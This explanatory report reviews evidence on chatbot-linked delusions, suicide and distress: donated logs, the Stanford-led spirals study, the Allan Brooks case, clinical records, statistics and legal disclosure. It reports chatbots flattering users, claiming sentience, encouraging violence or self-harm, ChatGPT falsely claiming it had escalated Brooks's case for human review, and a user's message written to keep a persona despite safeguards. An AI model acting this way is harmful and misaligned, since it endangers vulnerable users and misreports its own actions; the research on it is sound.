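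Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent a chat's address or identifier, which lets the recipient connect information to one conversation but doesn't reveal the text. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors see. Their privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, though Gemini sent data to Google's own analytics service. Seven sites offered private chats, and the researchers found no conversation text or identity details going from those chats to outsiders.

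The study shows that some chatbot companies give marketing or analytics firms conversation text that they would presumably refuse to give a researcher. OpenAI, which has resisted handing over conversations in court, was not among the three companies that leaked text, so the study doesn't show that its appeal to privacy is insincere.

The traffic also reveals a little about how companies study their users. Character.AI sent the user's email address to Statsig, a service for running experiments, along with a record of which experiments the account was in. Requests from ChatGPT's website also contained fields associated with Statsig. An outsider can see that a companion app is running A/B tests on its users, but not what the versions do or which result the company wants.

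Jazlan and colleagues sent one message per session, used only the Chrome browser and did not test mobile apps. Their method also can't detect data that a company passes on from its own servers. It can therefore prove that data went to an outside company, but not that none did.

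## What outsiders learn from donated, leaked and reported conversations

Users can share their own chat logs with anyone, so researchers can study real conversations without a company's permission. A single genuine log is enough to show that a chatbot behaved in a certain way and that the safeguards in place that day did not stop it. It also contains the weeks of earlier conversation that tests with simulated users leave out. But researchers depend on people handing over their logs, and those who do are an unusual group.

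### Where the conversations come from

In data donation, users give researchers copies of their own logs. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users download their whole history. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, ChatGPT's export includes the time of each message and the model behind each reply. It also includes the branches that a user abandoned by editing a message or asking for another answer, and some hidden messages that may have influenced the replies. A PDF of the same chat usually lacks all of this and is easier to alter. Donors cannot consent on behalf of the partners, colleagues and children they wrote about.

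WildChat, one of the public datasets, was released in 2024 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere. They built a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats recorded and published. The dataset has more than a million conversations, but they average only about two and a half exchanges each, so few resemble the long conversations in the harm cases. The users were anonymous, which protects them but prevents researchers from asking what happened to them afterwards. People still revealed a lot, even though they had explicitly agreed to publication. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests they studied, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and emails.

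Other conversations become public through shared links. In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box to make their chats discoverable, but many probably did not realise what that meant, and OpenAI soon removed the option. A month later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. The Washington Post later analysed 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and found that replies began with some form of "yes" about ten times as often as with "no". A person who sends a friend a link has not agreed to take part in research. People tend to share chats they find funny or impressive, and are unlikely to share ones they are ashamed of.

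Lawsuits reveal users' worst moments with chatbots. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a suit against OpenAI that describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. If the count is right, no usage limit or break reminder stopped the conversation. But lawyers choose such details to win cases, and when the user has died, relatives decide for them how much to reveal.

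### The delusional spirals study

The delusional spirals study, published in March 2026 by a team led from Stanford University, is the most detailed study of donated logs. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people to describe how a chatbot had harmed them and to upload their chats. They recruited through social media and word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by a chatbot, removed names from more logs and passed them on with the owners' consent. The team excluded logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to process, and logs without signs of delusion.

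That left 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Two of them supplied 48% of the messages, while five supplied a single conversation each. Where the model was known, it was GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in 12%. OpenAI supported the research with a gift and free use of its models, but the logs came from users and their families.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read logs and drew up 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, later reduced to 28. It then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A match required a score of at least 7 for most labels and at least 9 for those concerning harm.

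| Label | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

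More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition. That definition is broad and includes restating what the user said, which chatbots often do in ordinary conversations. The researchers had no logs of such conversations for comparison. The messages that attributed grand significance to users' ideas are more worrying. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

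Gemini also applied the labels too freely. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, it found a match in 49. Most of the human raters agreed with only 19 of those matches and found six that Gemini had missed, for a total of 25. The shares in the table could therefore be about twice as high as human raters would find, though the error varies by label.

The course of the conversations is more reliable evidence than the percentages, because the researchers read the transcripts themselves. One user started by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot played. Another showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about being sentient. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A third user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality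 despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into one conversation after another, which a researcher scripting a simulated user would probably not have thought of.

All 19 people treated the chatbot as a person. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

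The researchers found that romantic interest and claims of sentience went with longer conversations. They counted how many messages followed each message, then compared messages with and without a given label, adjusting for how far into the conversation they came. Claims of grand significance and of abilities the chatbot did not have were also among the seven labels with the strongest links to longer conversations. A company could suppress such messages for a random group of users to find out whether they keep people talking.

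For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. After violent messages, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement of violence, probably by mistake, since the online summary also gives 33.3%.

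Researchers can also use donated logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, had current chatbots write the next replies, and compared these with the originals. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Using real histories is more realistic than starting with a blank one, but they include the older chatbot's flattery, and a newer model may partly be continuing in the same tone. Someone who had talked to the newer model from the start might never have reached that point.

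### The Allan Brooks record

Allan Brooks's log shows the order in which the safeguards failed. Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, spent more than 300 hours over about three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a supposed mathematical discovery that he came to think could bring down the internet. He told Fortune (2026) that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check and that it kept reassuring him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that the discovery was false.

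Brooks then told ChatGPT to report to OpenAI what had happened. According to Adler, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later it added that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. ChatGPT had no way to request a review and could not see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

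A user who believed ChatGPT would have had no reason to contact anyone else, but Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering full transcripts and describing a "severe psychological impact". The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, support replied with general information about chatbots' mistakes and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. That would have reduced his report of psychological harm to a training signal about a single answer. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had read them. Adler acknowledges that support staff handle an enormous number of messages. Testing the chatbot alone would not have uncovered the support team's failure.

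Adler also ran the conversation through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". Adler told Nolan that this signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

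The results make it very likely that OpenAI's own tools would have flagged this conversation if the company had been running them. Their usefulness as an alarm would depend on how often they flag harmless conversations, which Landymore does not report. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

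False claims about what a chatbot can do may have misled other people in crisis. Adler describes a man who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He set out to provoke the police, who shot him dead in April 2025.

### Donated chats from companion apps

Brooks used ChatGPT, as did most people in the Stanford-led study for whom the model is known. Logs from companion apps are scarcer. The audit *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) used transcripts that people had donated to an earlier study.

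| App | Donated transcripts | Usable transcripts | Users | Median length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 57 | 47 | 45 | 30 |
| Character.AI | 496 | 98 | 47 | 32 |
| Total | 553 | 145 | 92 | |

The researchers removed chats that hardly went beyond a greeting, and role-play in which users spoke as fictional characters or narrators. Excluding these chats makes sense in a study of how chatbots respond to sincere distress, but it removed four-fifths of the Character.AI transcripts, so the rest are a poor guide to what people usually do on that app.

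Gemini sorted users' messages into five categories, including distress caused by outside events, inner distress and requests for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven. Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Overall, it predicted replies about as well as counting which kind of reply usually followed each kind of message, so readers can treat the results much like ordinary frequencies.

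When users expressed inner distress, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Character.AI was 11 points more likely to validate the user's feelings and 7 points more likely to agree with a belief. The paper also reports that, in a separate experiment with 110 participants, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions over four weeks. The donated chats can't show whether companion apps change in the same way.

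Chu and colleagues see follow-up questions as a strength because they can help someone work through a problem. But the category also includes the kind of question that drained some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study, so Replika's questions may reflect good support, a design that prolongs conversations, or some of each. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from transcripts what a company rewarded in training.

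The donated files did not include the characters' settings, so if a Character.AI character agreed with a troubled user's belief, the researchers could not tell whether the agreement came from the underlying model or from the character creator's instructions. The researchers probably undercounted pushback, because Gemini detected only about a third of the replies that human raters labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral to outside help.

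Donors had agreed to research use, and the researchers received the transcripts without names and did not release them. But like the Stanford-led team, they used Google's model to label the messages, so intimate conversations donated for academic research passed through another AI company's systems, though with identifying details removed.

### The 185 reports of harm

Many people who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative describe what happened but do not provide a log. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed such descriptions in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), using reports that the Human Line Project had collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with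 clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

Raters found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports. Grandiose beliefs (58 reports) were more common than persecutory ones (35), and 47 people thought the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102 reports, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The raters did not see the chats and relied on what people remembered and chose to mention, so the true number could be higher or lower. More than half of all 185 reports described social isolation, a third described a relationship breakdown, 17% described the loss of a job, and four reports described a suicide.

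Relatives and friends reported isolation more often than the people affected did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise the beliefs as false, by 38 points. People in the middle of a delusion do not describe it reliably, but relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases, and Morrin and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

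In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o's flattery and its new memory of past chats, both dating from April, made things worse. But the form opened that August, when recent experiences were fresh and newspapers had begun to cover such cases, so it would likely have drawn many reports of harm that began in those months anyway.

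The reports and the donated logs are not independent evidence. The Human Line Project also supplied participants for the Stanford-led study, Brooks helped that study's team find people, and the project's head is one of Morrin's co-authors. Some people may appear in both the reports and the logs.

### Hospital and clinic records

Clinical records avoid some of these problems, because doctors write notes about patients who would never fill in a form. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. An ethics board allowed this without requiring the patients' consent. The researchers looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of people with a psychotic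 disorder.

The researchers found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, or doctors may ask more questions about a first episode and write down more of the answers. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off new ones in only three.

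Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013% is the share of mental health patients whose doctors noted a harmful use of AI over more than three years. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% covers psychosis and mania from any cause among all users in a single week. The two figures measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's.

In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". They found 126 patients with relevant notes, and in 38 cases chatbot use had potentially done harm, according to PsyPost. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases, or 0.02% of all the patients. This is close to the Vanderbilt rate, though the studies used different definitions. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that some patients used chatbots constructively,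 to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, expects that many cases never appear in the notes.

Doctors also rarely see the conversations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but do not disclose what they told it. A few case reports describe what the chatbot said. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl in London with delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which the chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a cold, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes. In a second report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded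 that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause. Such reports can show what a chatbot told a patient shortly before or during an illness, but not whether the patient would have become ill without it.

### Who is missing

Chats from people who died appear in these collections only if someone else could open the person's account and suspected that a chatbot was involved. A parent who can't unlock their child's phone has no log to donate and may never learn that one exists.

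Many people who recovered are probably missing as well. Morrin and colleagues found a recovery mentioned in only eight of the 185 reports, but somebody who had a bad fortnight, stopped using the app and felt better has little reason to look for a support group. Their absence makes the typical outcome look worse than it is and keeps researchers from learning what helped them. Brooks recovered partly by asking a second chatbot, and nobody knows how often that works.

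People who still believe what the chatbot told them do not think they have been harmed. Relatives can report on their behalf, but the most isolated people may have no one close enough to notice. People who depend on a companion chatbot and are happy with it are also unlikely to volunteer for a study of harm, and some would object to being described as harmed.

These sources also include few children. Only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone under 18, and teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents are unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form. The Stanford-led study used only English-language logs. Deleted chats are usually gone, and they may include the ones that embarrassed or frightened users most.

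Collections of harmful conversations also leave out the people a chatbot helped. If ChatGPT talks someone out of a false belief, or gives them a crisis line number and they call it, they have no harm to report. A few donated logs contain moments when a safeguard worked, but those logs come from people whom the safeguards eventually failed to protect. Companies can fairly object when critics treat such logs as typical, but the companies hold the records that would show what is typical.

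## What cannot be calculated without company records

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. To turn that count into a risk, a researcher would need two more numbers:

Rate of harm = known cases / (share of cases found × people exposed)

Outsiders know of only the 50 cases that reporters found, so they cannot calculate how common these crises are. If reporters found every case, and only 10,000 people used ChatGPT heavily enough to be at risk, then 1 in 200 of those people had a crisis. Among all 800 million weekly users, the rate would be 1 in 16 million, or 1 in 160,000 if reporters found only one case in a hundred.

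### Accounts, people and heavy users

OpenAI could narrow this range a great deal by counting how many people sent more than 100 messages a day on at least 20 days of a month. This would be simple, because the company dataset used in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) records each user's daily message count, along with their date of first use, country, plan and age band. OpenAI publishes averages and growth rates, but does not appear to have published such a count.

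The total number of users is also uncertain, though this matters less. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a dispute over how many people that represents. Chatterji and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that accounts somewhat outnumber people. Someone can be counted twice if they have two email addresses, or if they use ChatGPT while logged out on both a phone and a laptop. If the 1.2 billion users were 1 billion people, every rate per person would be 20% higher, which is a small error compared with the gap between 1 in 200 and 1 in 16 million.

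Dividing by the number of users can also change which app ranks higher for reports of harm. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 126 involved ChatGPT and 15 involved Character.AI. If Character.AI had 20 million users and ChatGPT had 800 million, Character.AI would have 0.75 reports per million users, nearly five times ChatGPT's 0.16.

### What a small study can rule out

If a harm affects a share p of people, the chance that a random sample of n people contains no case is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A study that finds no cases among n people can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n (the "rule of three"). OpenAI estimates the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania at 0.07%. To rule out that rate, a study would have to find no cases among about 4,300 randomly chosen people, or about 6,100 if its interviews catch only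 70% of cases.

Most studies of chatbot users are much smaller. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The table shows the most that these studies and the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab could have ruled out if researchers had checked every participant and found no cases.

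| Study | People using a chatbot | Highest rate still possible | Equivalent among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-day companion trial | about 92 | 3.3% | 26 million |
| Character.AI follow-up | 439 | 0.68% | 5.5 million |
| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial | 981 | 0.31% | 2.4 million |
| A random sample | 4,300 | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The first row assumes that half the participants received the companion. None of the three studies was designed to detect psychosis, and none recruited a random sample of users, so they rule out less than the table shows. Their reassuring results apply to common, mild effects such as loneliness.

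### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

The world suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, about 71,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. This estimate depends heavily on which population's rate is used. The regional rate below comes from Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), and the American rates come from Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*.

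| If users had the suicide rate of | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| the Eastern Mediterranean region, 2021 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| the world, 2021 | 8.9 | 71,000 |
| the United States, 2024 | 13.7 | 110,000 |
| Americans aged 15 to 34, 2024 | 15.2 | 122,000 |

A better estimate would divide users into groups by country, age and sex, multiply the size of each group by its suicide rate, and add up the results. The proportion of men and women alone can change the estimate substantially. Worldwide, 12.3 men and 5.6 women per 100,000 died by suicide in 2021. Chatterji and colleagues report that about 80% of active users in ChatGPT's first months had typically masculine first names, compared with 48% by June 2025. Applying the worldwide rates to those shares gives expected suicide rates of 11.0 and 8.8 per 100,000 users, a drop of a fifth due only to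 the larger share of women.

Age probably shifts the figure in the opposite direction, because the world rate includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and are not supposed to have accounts. OpenAI has the country and age data to do most of this calculation, but the death rates would still be uncertain. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that 97 of 183 countries, with about 61% of the world's suicides, lack good enough death registration, so their figures come from statistical models.

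If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 5%, it would cause about 3,600 deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 5%, it would prevent about as many. The uncertainty about how many deaths to expect is larger than either effect.

National suicide statistics are little help in determining whether chatbots cause harm. The American suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, and 14.1 in 2023, according to *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By 2024 it was 13.7. That fall isn't evidence that chatbots save lives or that they are harmless. About 28% of American adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. If it had raised their suicide risk by 5%, the national rate would have risen by about 0.2 per 100,000, which is less than it changed in several recent years for other reasons.

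Counting deaths that followed a conversation with a chatbot doesn't show whether the chatbot caused them. By July 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users equalled about 10% of the world's adults. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users were otherwise average, about one in ten adults who died by suicide would still have used it in the preceding week. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is much stronger evidence about that one death, but it doesn't show how often such deaths happen.

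OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning is, leaving aside classifier errors, the share of users who are planning suicide multiplied by the share of those who tell ChatGPT. It could mean that 0.5% are planning suicide and 30% of them tell ChatGPT, or that 0.2% are planning it and 75% tell ChatGPT. Platformer compared OpenAI's figures with a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide during 2024. But the survey covers a year instead of a week, and thoughts instead of disclosed plans, so nobody can tell from the two numbers whether ChatGPT users are worse off than other people.

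### Which cases come to light

Selection bias arises when the people in a sample differ from everyone else in a way that affects the answer. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 23% of their reports, but selection bias could produce a similar figure even if intensive use made no difference to the risk. Suppose 3% of users are intensive, and their crises are ten times as likely to reach a support group because relatives have seen them constantly using their phones. Intensive users would then make up 24% of the reports.

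The questions on a form can have a similar effect. In the same collection, 55% of people who reported harm to themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% in the reports from relatives and others. The form for relatives and others didn't ask about diagnoses, so the 9% includes only cases where someone mentioned one. The combined figure of 32% is therefore little help in judging whether chatbots mostly harm people who were already ill.

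Studies also miss what happens to people who drop out. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants between the two surveys. If 2% of those who stayed had developed a serious problem, that would be nine people. The rate for the original group would then be 0.8% if nobody who left had the problem, and 7% if a tenth of them did. Researchers can adjust for differences in the first survey between those who stayed and those who left, but not for a breakdown that happened afterwards. A company loses track of far fewer people because it has logs for everyone who signed up, including those who quit after a week.

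### When distress comes first

Frequent users of chatbots may be distressed because of the chatbot, or they may use it a lot because they are distressed. The second possibility, reverse causation, can produce a strong link between heavy use and distress even when the chatbot causes no harm. Suppose 2% of users were in distress before they first opened the app, and 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 5% of everyone else. About 11% of heavy users would then be people who were already distressed, compared with about 1.5% of other users.

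| | In distress | Not in distress | Share in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 6,000 | 49,000 | 10.9% |
| Other users | 14,000 | 931,000 | 1.5% |

Heavy users are seven times as likely to be in distress, though the chatbot has made nobody worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, and finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It also notes that systematic studies are lacking, so the absence of clear evidence is not very reassuring.

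Following people over time helps somewhat. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries every four months for a year. Feeling more isolated predicted more social use of chatbots later, and more social use predicted feeling more isolated later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Their study better supports the idea that isolation leads to chatbot use than the idea that chatbot use leads to isolation, although each could well increase the other.

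Zhang and colleagues found that people who stayed closely engaged with Character.AI had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The effect through in-person time was small, about 0.02 standard deviations. Its direction is also unclear, since the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who became depressed a month earlier might have stopped seeing friends and turned to the chatbot because of it.

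A company's records are much more detailed than a survey every four or 12 months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a 0.1% sample of new accounts in 28-day windows and finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. It also sorts their messages into 53 categories. If a label for distress were added, the same data would show whether signs of distress tend to appear before or after a person's use rises. That order wouldn't be conclusive, because a person entering a manic episode may start writing to a chatbot all night before saying anything a classifier would recognise. The heavy use would then appear first in the log and look like the cause.

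### Release dates and A/B assignments

Changes that the company makes are more useful than changes in people's own habits, because users' moods don't decide when an update arrives. HH, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, was in full use for only about a weekend in April 2025. If it quickly made people worse, a daily count of flagged users should have risen over that weekend and dropped again afterwards. Growth in the number of users would not reverse itself within a week. Only 86 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied gave even a month for when the harm began, which is far too coarse to show such a spike.Staggered releases can also catch harm that takes longer to appear. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks reached subscribers in June 2026 and free users in August, so in July free users could serve as a comparison group:

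Effect = change among subscribers − change among free users

In a hypothetical example, if flagged cases rose from 70 to 90 per 100,000 among subscribers and from 72 to 80 among free users, the estimated effect would be 20 − 8, or 12 per 100,000. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Outsiders can look up the release dates but don't have case counts for each plan. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors allows a similar comparison between users just under and just over 18.

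A/B tests don't need this assumption, because they assign users at random. If OpenAI kept the conversations from its test of HH and the list of who got which version, it could still run today's classifiers on both groups and compare the results. It should count each user in their original group, including people who stopped using ChatGPT, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.

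A company with hundreds of past tests could also plot how much each change raised daily return visits against how much it raised signs of distress. If the two usually rose together, that would be direct evidence that pursuing engagement harms users. If they were unrelated, the companies' critics would lose one of their main arguments.

Rare outcomes strain even this method. For a harm with rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups, a test that detects the difference four times out of five needs roughly

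n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. To detect a 10% rise in suicides from 8.9 per 100,000 a year, that comes to more than 18 million people per group, followed for a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but companies usually end a test once they have picked a winner. They could instead leave a small share of users on the old version for some months, provided nobody has reason to think that version is dangerous.

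All of these methods compare versions or features of a chatbot with one another. They don't show how users would have fared without a chatbot, because companies have no logs for people who never signed up.

### Counts, transcripts and what happens offline

Many of the missing answers don't require anyone outside the company to read a private conversation.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
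|---|---|
| How many people use the chatbot for hours every day? | Counts of users by time spent |
| Did signs of distress rise after an update? | Daily counts of flagged users by model version |
| Did one version do worse than another? | Counts of flagged users in each A/B group |
| How often is the classifier wrong? | A sample of transcripts, flagged and unflagged |
| Who first raised a false belief, the user or the chatbot? | The full transcript, with dates |
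| Did the chatbot discourage someone from seeking help? | The full transcript, including earlier chats it could draw on |
| Did the person recover, lose a job, enter hospital or die? | Interviews, medical records or death records |

Companies can't tell from their logs what happened to users after they stopped chatting. Someone who stops writing may have died, recovered, opened a second account or switched to another company's chatbot. Logs also can't show whether a user who promised to call a crisis line did so. For some of the chats in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, journalists' reporting corroborated the real-life events.

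*Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* tracks these visits in the United States from 2021 to 2025 by sex and age group, but the totals can't show which patients had been talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI has already linked its data to outside records. Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room to compare the messages of about 130,000 users with information on their jobs and education. A data clean room is a secure system in which neither side can see the other's individual records, and this one released only results that covered at least 100 people. The same arrangement could link chatbot use to hospital or death records, though health data would need stricter legal safeguards and probably users' consent.

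The link would also have to cover many more people. At the world rate, about 12 of 130,000 people would die by suicide in a year, too few for the clean room to release. It would take about 1.1 million people to reach 100 expected deaths in a year, and many more to compare heavy users with light ones. Such a study would also leave out much of the world, because most countries with reliable death registration are rich.

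## Laws, lawsuits and access schemes that bring out information

Courts and governments can force a chatbot company to hand over records it would not choose to publish. Most of these records go first to people who are not allowed to share them, such as opposing lawyers or state investigators. The public later sees some or none of them.

| Route | Who must reveal what | Who sees it first | When | What the public sees |
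|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Each side in a lawsuit hands over relevant records | The other side's lawyers and experts | Months or years after the suit begins | Whatever enters the open court record |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Seven companies describe how they earn money from engagement and test for harm | Commission staff | From autumn 2025 | A report, if the commission writes one |
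| State investigation of OpenAI | OpenAI hands over records on engagement, retention, adverts and minors | State attorneys general | From June 2026 | Any lawsuit or settlement that follows |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators count crisis referrals and describe their procedures | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from July 2027 | The data, on the office's website |
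| EU Digital Services Act | Very large services assess risks, undergo audits and open data to approved researchers | The European Commission, auditors and researchers | From four months after designation | Edited reports and the researchers' findings |
| Share offerings | A company selling shares describes the risks to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Before the sale | The whole prospectus |
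| White House accord | Six companies submit to outside auditors | The auditors | Companies must hire them by 31 December 2026 | Unclear |

### Discovery in the cases against OpenAI

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The other side normally has 30 days to answer a written request, and a judge settles disputes over relevance. People suing OpenAI can therefore ask for the results of an A/B test, staff messages about a release, or the safety flags on one account.

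In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, so OpenAI can produce internal documents once for all of them. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

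The coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), covers a suit by Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose million-word log Adler analysed. Brooks has both sides of the conversation but no record of what happened inside OpenAI. Discovery could show whether the company's systems flagged the chat in May 2025, whether an employee saw the flags, and who read his messages to the support team.

Families sometimes don't have even a record of the chatbot conversation. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Police there began investigating his devices after his death, and Focal News reports that the family went three months without information.

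OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the families would lose their claims under product liability law, which can hold a company responsible for a defect even if it was careful. Their negligence claims would remain, and those depend at least as much on what the company knew and did, so OpenAI's internal records would still be relevant.

Little of what the lawyers read will reach the public soon. In cases like these, a judge usually issues a protective order, which lets lawyers and experts see confidential documents but forbids them to use them outside the case. A document becomes public mainly when one side relies on it in a motion or at trial, and even then a judge can seal it. Families were already suing social media companies in 2022, but the filings about Meta's abandoned experiment on leaving Facebook did not become public until November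 2025.

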